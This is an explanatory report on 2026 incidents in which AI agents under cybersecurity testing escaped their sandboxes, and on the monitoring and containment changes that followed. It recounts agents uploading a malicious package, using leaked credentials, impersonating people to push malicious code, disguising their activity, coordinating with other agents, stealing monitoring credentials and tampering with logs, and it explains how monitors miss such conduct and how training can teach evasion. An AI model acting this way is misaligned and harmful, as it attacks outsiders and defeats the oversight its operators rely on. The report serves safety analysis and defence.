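Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen real systems installed it instead. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that automatically test new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database.

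Network isolation failed, and apparently nobody had tested it properly. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the fault sooner. The two victims it had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins either. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search. A spokesperson declined to name the victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

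### How the search widened

On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its security tests and began searching its runs for incidents. It had found three by the next day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought the agent could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search because there was a lot to read and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, whose staff had reviewed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The first search depended on Anthropic knowing which runs might have been online, and the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about that.

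Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is much more reassuring than the first, but finding four out of four is weak evidence of how many incidents it might miss. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like, and the result does not rule out less severe cases.

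### The AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to know what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test, some aimed at real people.

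| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort, so the 21 per cent figure probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start something like this by itself.

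In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts failed only because a person was careful.

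The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

That was a fast response, but some agents had already been acting outside the test for up to three days. The discovery was also partly luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, so it might have missed the same activity over an ordinary connection. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

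### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular let one of Meta's models reach the internet. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same problem in its test environment that Anthropic had reported. Meta promised a report on its investigation but doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

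Other details of the Meta case are less certain. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the victim's internal systems. The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter questioning Meta's safeguards, treats the model's name as part of Meta's own disclosure. But according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, Meta hadn't publicly confirmed the name.

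Google's case dates from May but became public only in September, when the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. Kerns (2026) explains in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Irregular was testing Gemini models that got onto the open internet by mistake and broke into three companies' servers. The models reportedly retrieved no information. Menon reports in *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* that they got in by guessing passwords and using exposed login details. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* criticises Google for keeping quiet for months.

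Google doesn't seem to have published an account of its own. Without one, outsiders can't compare Gemini's conduct with that of the Claude models, whose transcripts Anthropic has described in detail.

Irregular ran or built the tests in all the company cases. Outside testers offer exercises that a developer might not think of, and their results are more independent. But a mistake in one supplier's environment can expose several developers' models, much as one package server exposed many of OpenAI's runs. Irregular told reporters in August that it was writing a paper on containing such tests, and Anthropic has since set requirements for outside testers.

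### Four possible causes

The cases differ in why the connection was open and in whether the agent had an honest way to finish.

| Case | Why the internet was open | Limits in the prompt | Could the agent finish as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Misconfiguration | None on where to look | No, once it had cut off its target |
| Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | None on where to look | Unclear; it had failed for about 1,800 actions |
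| Anthropic's research model | Misconfiguration | None on where to look | No, once its target had shut down |
| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | Misconfiguration | None on where to look | Unclear; Anthropic isn't sure what the intended solution was |
| AISI | Deliberate choice | No ban on deceiving people online | Yes, but faulty prompts in some runs suggested otherwise |
| Meta | Misconfiguration | Not public | Not public |
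| Google | Misconfiguration, according to press reports | Not public | Not public |

#### The open connection

A misconfigured network is the easiest of these causes to fix, because the connection check that suits training environments would work here too.

AISI's situation is harder because its agents had a legitimate use for the internet. It is now adding the detailed network controls it already had in its other evaluations to its cyber ranges. A list of permitted sites would help, but many security tools are on GitHub, where the worst of the activity took place. AISI would probably need to let agents download from GitHub but not post there.

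#### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic tested the effect of an impossible task by resampling, which means cutting a transcript at a chosen point, changing the model's input there, and running the model again to see whether it acts differently. The researchers gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. When the run restarted from the moment the model's target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it restarted later, after the model had begun reasoning about whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

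So a working exit would probably have prevented that incident, and perhaps the one in January, when the agent tried eight times to leave. But impossible tasks can't explain every case, because AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

According to the AI Incident Database, agents given an impossible task in a test by Trajectory Labs also probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, and some impersonated employees to ask for information about a benchmark. According to an entry dated 20 October, agents in a later, unapproved test got around a redirect meant to keep them away and reached the site again. Epoch reported that the agents obtained nothing confidential.

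#### Unclear limits

In July Anthropic suggested that its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Its later experiments make this less convincing. Researchers resampled Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and added a message telling it to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when three turns had passed.

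Those runs began when the attack was already under way, and a clear rule at the start might keep an agent from starting an attack. But the Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so an operator shouldn't rely on one sentence at the beginning. Repeating the limits during a run takes little effort and would probably work better.

### Operational failure or misconduct by the model?

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its prompts had told the models there was no internet, and the exercise required them to attack something. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a real-looking company may not have seemed out of place. None of the models pursued a goal of its own. The research model, the newest of the three involved, stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign.

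By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It still blamed the open connection, but it also found two kinds of misconduct by the models, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a reckless one keeps trying to finish its task even when that could do harm. Anthropic also regretted using what its models had written to make strong claims about what they believed.

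#### What resampling showed

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of its tool calls to other copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. These copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

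Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it decided to upload the package, and varied the evidence about its surroundings. With stronger signs of a real network, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it still went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of runs either way. If the model had been attacking because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it should have attacked less often when it had doubts.

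After an explicit message that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route to upload the package, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated registry instead. The July explanation is therefore partly right, since the model held back when the evidence left no room for doubt, but when the evidence was less certain, it took the doubt as a reason to go ahead.

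Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack.

| What Anthropic added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Runs in which the model still accessed the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
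| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

This fits the view that unclear instructions contributed to the incident, but it doesn't excuse the model's actions. The model almost never checked whether it had permission before downloading and deleting strangers' data. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had.

Resampling makes the research model's decision to stop less reassuring. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If each further ten actions carried a fresh 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked from one stretch to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

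#### How strong is this evidence?

Resampling measures what a model does, which is an advantage over asking it to explain itself. But the transcripts already contained many questionable actions, and the model may have been continuing that pattern. In the longer replays, a Claude model simulated the tool results, and other models graded much of the output. Comparisons between versions of the same transcript are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

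Anthropic also used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output suggested that the model registered them as real. This output can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic considers the evidence inconclusive.

A comparison between models supports the view that the models misbehaved. Anthropic gave eight models a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. Because all of them faced the same kind of badly designed task, the task alone can't explain these differences. The absolute rates may be too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any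 model that concluded it was in a simulation was right.

AISI's case is also hard to explain as an operational failure alone. AISI saw an agent disguise its earlier activity and leave instructions for other agents. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's test. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents in its own four incidents, but that assessment excludes AISI's test. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

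The evidence favours Anthropic's September view. Closing the connection would have kept all of these agents away from outsiders, and the operators are responsible for leaving it open. But once online, some agents ignored warnings that should have stopped them, and some models did so much more readily than others.

The distinction matters for products, where an agent may have internet access for good reasons. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because users don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for caution. In simulated programming and data tasks that were impossible without probing or breaking out of the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its published figure for the older Sonnet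 4.6 is higher, at 70 per cent.

### METR's investigation

Nearly all the evidence about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case, but it has withheld the other transcripts to protect the companies affected.

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its case, though the two were still settling what the review would cover.

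In the meantime, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, but neither is the promised investigation of the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as fairly lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more private data but concerns AI that speeds up AI research.

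## Since August 2026: monitoring that can stop a run

Before the summer's incidents, OpenAI was checking the chain of thought in many of its main training runs and in most of its staff's coding work, but not in the evaluations whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Since August, both companies have extended monitoring to much more of their training and evaluation, and an alert can now end a run.

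### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Host sensors | Programs starting, files changing, attempts to gain root rights | Effects on other machines; anything the agent hides after taking over the host |
| Network traffic | Destinations, amounts of data, scans of other machines | The contents of encrypted connections; misuse of a permitted service |
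| Use of accounts and credentials | Which account did what; new administrator accounts | Which agent acted, if several share an account; misuse that resembles normal use |
| Tool calls | The exact command and the result the agent received | What a script does once it is running; whether anyone wanted the action |
| Chain of thought | The agent's plan and reasons, often before it acts | Reasoning the model doesn't write down; reasons that sound better than they are |

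Host, network and account records don't depend on the model's description of its own behavior. OpenAI got two of its alerts from such records, one for the port sweep on 27 June and one for the unusual account activity on 19 July. But these records rarely show what an agent is trying to do, so in both cases responders had to work out that ExploitGym runs were the cause.

What network monitoring can detect also depends on where the operator does it. When an agent reaches a website through a package server, the sandbox's traffic shows only a connection to that server, so the operator has to monitor the server's outgoing traffic too. Somebody also has to keep the logs and read them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the environments in which Claude attacked real companies, and who was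 responsible for reviewing them.

The chain of thought often supplies the missing explanation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cautions that this text may not match the model's internal computation, but finds that the two are often meaningfully related. A METR researcher playing the role of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) reports that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

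An agent that can change the records can defeat all of this monitoring. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI stole credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. Other agents had tried to alter their own logs to hide cheating from the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that operators should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other critical security system.

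### Blocking and offline monitors

A blocking monitor examines an action before it runs and can stop it, while an offline monitor reads the records afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review are both blocking monitors.

A monitor that blocks actions can prevent harm, but it has to work quickly because the agent waits for it, and it can't see the agent's later actions. An offline monitor can read a whole run, use a slower model and compare different runs. This helps when no single action looks serious, as when an agent leaves a short note on a shared server. But by the time an offline monitor flags a problem, the agent may have already sent files out or deleted a database.

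"Offline" monitoring can involve very different delays. OpenAI's monitors can flag an agent within minutes, while it is still working, whereas Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

Blocking monitors also differ in what happens after a block. Auto mode refuses the action and lets the agent try something else. Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories), ends the whole task when it flags an action. This is safer with a persistent agent, but it makes false alarms much more disruptive. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. If each block ended the run, an agent taking 500 harmless actions would have an 87 per cent chance of being stopped by a false alarm (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, assuming that the errors are independent).

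A monitor that ends runs therefore needs to look for a narrower set of behaviors. Anthropic's classifier looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it and unexpected internet access. Ordinary programming should rarely involve any of these. A hacking test requires some probing, however, so the classifier still has to determine which systems the agent is allowed to attack.

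### One alert from detection to a stopped run

In September, OpenAI published the case of the training agent that used address lookups to contact an outside chatbot. The timings, which Rein cites, show where the delay was:

1. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes.
2. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.
3. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

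About 90% of the time passed after a person had started looking, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. A deadline for the decision could have saved up to two hours.

OpenAI announced such a deadline in August. The most severe alerts now page on-call staff at any hour, who are expected to respond at once. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof has changed since 27 June, when responders understood what the agents were doing and still let the run continue.

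The deadline could have prevented the credential theft on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had paged someone, and that person had paused the right runs half an hour later, OpenAI would have stopped the agents more than two hours before they stole the credentials for OpenAI's stored secrets.

But the responders would have had to know which runs to pause. OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but didn't report that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family until 23 July. On 29 July it found another copy still running. OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop all evaluations of a given type, or all those using a given kind of agent, so that responders don't have to search for them one by one.

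### What the two companies now operate

The companies say some of these controls are working and others are planned. The table gives their status in late August and early September 2026.

| | In operation | In development or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | The classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person | Further hardening of sandboxes |
| Anthropic's training | A modified classifier in higher-risk environments | An updated version, which some paused environments need before they can restart |
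| Anthropic's internal agents | Offline monitoring of nearly all use | Controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors on training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Coverage of every workload in which a model has tools |
| OpenAI's response | Round-the-clock paging; the 30-minute rule; responders can end an experiment | Automatic shutdown if nobody answers; tools to halt a whole class of evaluations |

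OpenAI's monitors check the chain of thought, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for Astra, its newer and more capable family of models, whenever the model has tools, including outside training and evaluation. In August, OpenAI was still adding host sensors and tripwires (decoys that no legitimate program should touch).

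OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and to pause the run within another 30 minutes. Even if it meets both targets, the run could continue for an hour after detection. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Anthropic's classifier already stops runs automatically in evaluations, where a false alarm only interrupts a test.

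Monitoring can cover nearly all internal use without reading all of it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, one offline monitor read 25 per cent of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, along with their prompts, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic involving tools. The chance of catching misbehaviour therefore depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves.

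| Harmful calls in a run | Chance of reading at least one at 25% | Chance of reading at least one at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 94% | 2% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

These figures assume that the monitor picks calls at random. The monitor must also recognise a harmful call when it reads one. Sampling is much better at catching long attacks, like those of the summer, than a single harmful call like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Anthropic announced wider offline monitoring on 31 August, so some of the rates may have risen since.

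Two outsiders, Rein and Kaufman, spent three weeks testing an earlier version of OpenAI's system, as it stood on and before 21 July. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

### Re-tests on the summer's incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents to see which would have caught them. The percentages below are shares of the agent's actions or turns.

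| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking, shown actions only | More than 40% flagged | More than 40% flagged | More than 40% flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged | Caught, because the model mentioned the harm |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Probably missed |

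Anthropic says its new blocking monitors also catch these behaviours "reliably", but gives no rate.

The filters against hacking did best, but this is little evidence that they can recognise an agent that has gone too far. When they were also given the instructions, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped a well-run test just as readily.

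Auto mode's results depend on what the agent does after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, and the research model rarely resumed its attack. A 7 per cent block rate might therefore have been more useful than it looks. If blocks came at random, the research model would have had an 11 per cent chance of taking 30 actions without one (0.93³⁰). But blocks probably cluster, and the damage might have happened during a long stretch without any. Anthropic doesn't think auto mode would have reliably prevented harm in that case.

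#### The incident the offline monitor missed

The offline monitor would probably have missed the most serious of the three incidents. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as a reason to permit its actions. The monitor flagged one per cent of the nearly 1,900 actions, or about 19. Anthropic counts this as a miss, presumably because so few flags would have looked like ordinary false alarms. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

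The chain of thought is still useful to monitors. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. The tool calls and results alone didn't trigger a flag. An operator could run one check with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate if either raises an alarm. On these transcripts, the pair would have caught all three incidents, though with more false alarms.

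Anthropic plans to make its offline monitoring harder to mislead in this way. Meanwhile, it has added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

#### OpenAI's day of warning

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been valuable, but it might not have prevented all the damage. The agents first reached the internet about 76 hours before they extracted credentials from Hugging Face, and they took over the application at Modal about 44 hours before the extraction. "More than a day" could mean just over 24 hours, which would have been too late for Modal's customer, or 60 hours, which could have protected both the customer and Hugging Face.

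The claim also covers only the page, not how staff respond to it. The new 30-minute rule makes another decision like the one on 27 June less likely, but re-testing the monitor doesn't show whether tired staff would follow the rule at four in the morning.

#### Why hindsight makes the evidence weak

The companies already knew what had happened when they ran these tests. OpenAI used its findings to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed version includes those improvements, OpenAI tested the monitor on cases it had tuned the monitor to find. Anthropic built its blocking monitors after the first incidents came to light. The next incident may look different. For example, the second message board used by OpenAI's agents took a different form from the first.

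Re-tests on known incidents also don't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every action would catch every incident but be useless in practice. Saved transcripts don't show how an agent would react to being monitored, although Anthropic's resampling partly shows what it would do after a block.

A stronger test would mix new, staged incidents into ordinary work without telling the responders, then measure how many incidents they stopped, how quickly they stopped them, and how many harmless runs they interrupted. In August, OpenAI was adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and these could form part of such a test.

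### A thousand alerts for one incident

Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks and one of them is a real incident. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless runs. Reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms (999,999 × 0.001) and, nine times in ten, one true alert. The chance that any particular alert is real is therefore about 0.09 per cent. If each alert took half an hour to check, reviewers would need about 500 hours to check them all.

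A more sensitive monitor would barely help, since perfect detection would still leave 1,000 false alarms. To make about half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to one in a million.

The result changes completely where incidents are common. The next table applies the same monitor to rates from earlier cases.

| Real cases | Real alerts per million runs | False alarms per million runs | Share of alerts that are real |
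|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01%, the rate at which Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in training | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 in 122, the share of AISI's test runs with unsanctioned actions | 74,000 | 920 | 99% |

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. This is a serious objection to paging someone about every flag in routine work, but it is much weaker for hacking tests, where an alert is far more likely to be real. An operator can reasonably stop a hacking test automatically when it is flagged, and have flags from routine work checked again before acting on them.

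#### A second stage

Anthropic searched its past runs for incidents in two stages, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first stage sent only 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts to the more expensive second stage, reducing the number it had to read by a factor of 52.

Two stages can do the same for the 1,000 alerts. Suppose a second reviewer correctly dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and passes on 90 per cent of the real incidents. People would then see about 10 false alarms instead of 1,000, and roughly one alert in 13 would be real. However, overall detection would fall from 90 to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), because either stage can miss the incident.

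This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. The stages in Anthropic's search were partly independent, because the first looked for signs of internet access and the second read for meaning. But two language models reading the same persuasive reasoning might both accept it, and the second would then remove false alarms without correcting the first one's misses. A second stage also can't recover a transcript that the first never passed on.

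Anthropic's routine offline monitoring also has a second stage, which leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. People can examine that many properly, but they can still be wrong. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments.

### When training teaches a model to evade the monitor

A monitor can end an evaluation run without changing the model, but in training, anything the monitor does to the reward also affects what the model learns.

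Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an impossible task and tries to break out of its sandbox in four of them. The monitor stops three, which earn nothing, but misses the fourth, which gets the answer and earns the reward. Under the GRPO weighting described earlier, the undetected escape gets a weight of +3.9, while the three stopped attempts get −0.26, the same as the twelve honest failures. The update therefore pushes the model towards the undetected escape. Over many updates, the model could learn to avoid the monitor instead of staying in the sandbox.

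OpenAI saw a related effect when it trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising the model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the model hide its intentions. The monitor would then detect less misbehaviour even though most of it continued.

Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. One possible way to do this is to discard flagged attempts, so that detection brings neither a reward nor a penalty. The model would then have no penalty to avoid, but an escape that the classifier missed could still earn a reward. Repairing the task would remove the reason to escape. Operators can also run a separate monitor that never affects training and compare its findings with the classifier's. If the classifier detects less and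 less misbehaviour while the separate monitor detects as much as before, the model may be learning to evade the classifier.

OpenAI faces a similar choice because it is adding reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training while relying on monitors to detect that behaviour. If the reward models and monitors evaluate the same reasoning, the training could gradually make the monitors less reliable.

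Models may become harder to monitor even without this pressure. OpenAI tested how well its models could control the content of their chain of thought. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some sabotage tests, Astra also got past monitors that had access only to its reasoning. Monitors that also had access to its actions did much better, and OpenAI's deployed system uses both. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to greater ability, not to training on the chain of thought. It warns that similar declines in monitorability in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors. It is looking into alternatives that use a model's internal activity instead of its words.

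## Since August 2026: preparing, running and closing down an agent workload

A monitor can act only after an agent has started to do something wrong. Operators have also changed what they do before a run starts and after they stop one. Anthropic concluded in August that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the agent off the internet.

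### Before the agent starts

The first job is to check that the sandbox is closed. By default, Anthropic now wants a hacking test to have only one outside connection, to the interface that runs the model, with the key for that connection kept outside the sandbox. Operators have to verify this before every evaluation. They should test from inside a fresh sandbox with the same network rules as the real runs, because Amazon's "no internet" label proved wrong on all six sandboxes tested.

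Besides trying to open a website directly from the sandbox, the operator needs to check whether any service the sandbox can reach will fetch outside material on request. OpenAI's July runs would have passed the first test, because the network blocked direct connections and the agents went through the package server instead.

Next, the model that is about to take the test reads the sandbox's configuration and looks for weaknesses. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends close human supervision, no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the first. It also recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

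Suppose an agent finds a way out once in 1,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, twenty supervised attempts have about a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, while an evaluation of 1,000 runs has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model told to escape should succeed more often than one that starts trying without being told to, so the real difference between the two chances is probably smaller. A model might also find a way out and not report it, which is one reason for a person to read the records.

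The operator then confirms that the task has a solution, much as for a training task. AISI is adding checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. A task that passes at the start can still become unsolvable during the run. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agent lost access to its target partway through, so the harness should also check during the run that the target still responds, and end the run if it doesn't.

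The prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone has left the network open by mistake. The claim would then be false, and an agent that gets online may conclude that whatever it has found must be simulated.

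Finally, somebody has to have the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's guide for companies advises documenting who responds, how they stop unsafe work and what has to happen before work resumes. It's worth having that person stop a harmless run beforehand to find out whether their account has the necessary rights.

### What a product harness adds

An operator also chooses which harness and standing instructions to use. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task in ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. It reports elsewhere that with Codex's harness and instructions, the tendency can fall below 1 per cent of its level under the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses to test research models.

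The two figures agree in size, but it's unclear whether OpenAI ran two experiments or described one twice. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary and gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. It also changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which helped.

The missing baseline matters because the remaining risk depends on it. If half of the runs attacked outside systems before, a hundredfold reduction would leave about five such runs in 1,000. If the baseline was 1 per cent, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one attack in 1,000 runs. The operator needs a closed network in either case.

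OpenAI also doesn't say whether the models solved as many tasks with the product's instructions as without them. If they did, there would be little reason to run most tests without the instructions. If they solved fewer, an operator could use the product harness for most runs and keep the bare harness for a small, closely supervised set.

### Rules for outside testers

Most of these checks come from practices that Anthropic now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The practices apply in full wherever a tester runs hacking evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, as Irregular did. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards don't have to follow them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself, and it has resumed outside testing on these terms.

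During a run, the tester must operate a live monitor that reads the model's thinking, its actions and its network traffic. The monitor needs the scope of the exercise, because a command that is legitimate against one machine in a hacking test can be an attack on a stranger if the model runs it against another. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end it.

When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI has adopted a similar rule. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas its hacking tests used to have it by default.

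Anthropic asks testers to commit to these practices, but its post describes no way of checking that they comply. It has some leverage because it decides who gets the models. In August it was still writing companion rules for the partners who use Mythos 5 without these safeguards for other work.

### The rebuilt infrastructure

Checks before a run can't find every flaw, so both companies have also changed what an agent finds if it escapes its sandbox. OpenAI designed its new research environment on the assumption that agents will sometimes take over a machine or a shared service.

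OpenAI now requires high-risk code, including code that models write, to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Separate network rules apply at the sandbox and across the whole cluster, so an agent that gets past the first set should still face the second. OpenAI has also added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents that controlled part of its cloud created new public entry points, which could have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

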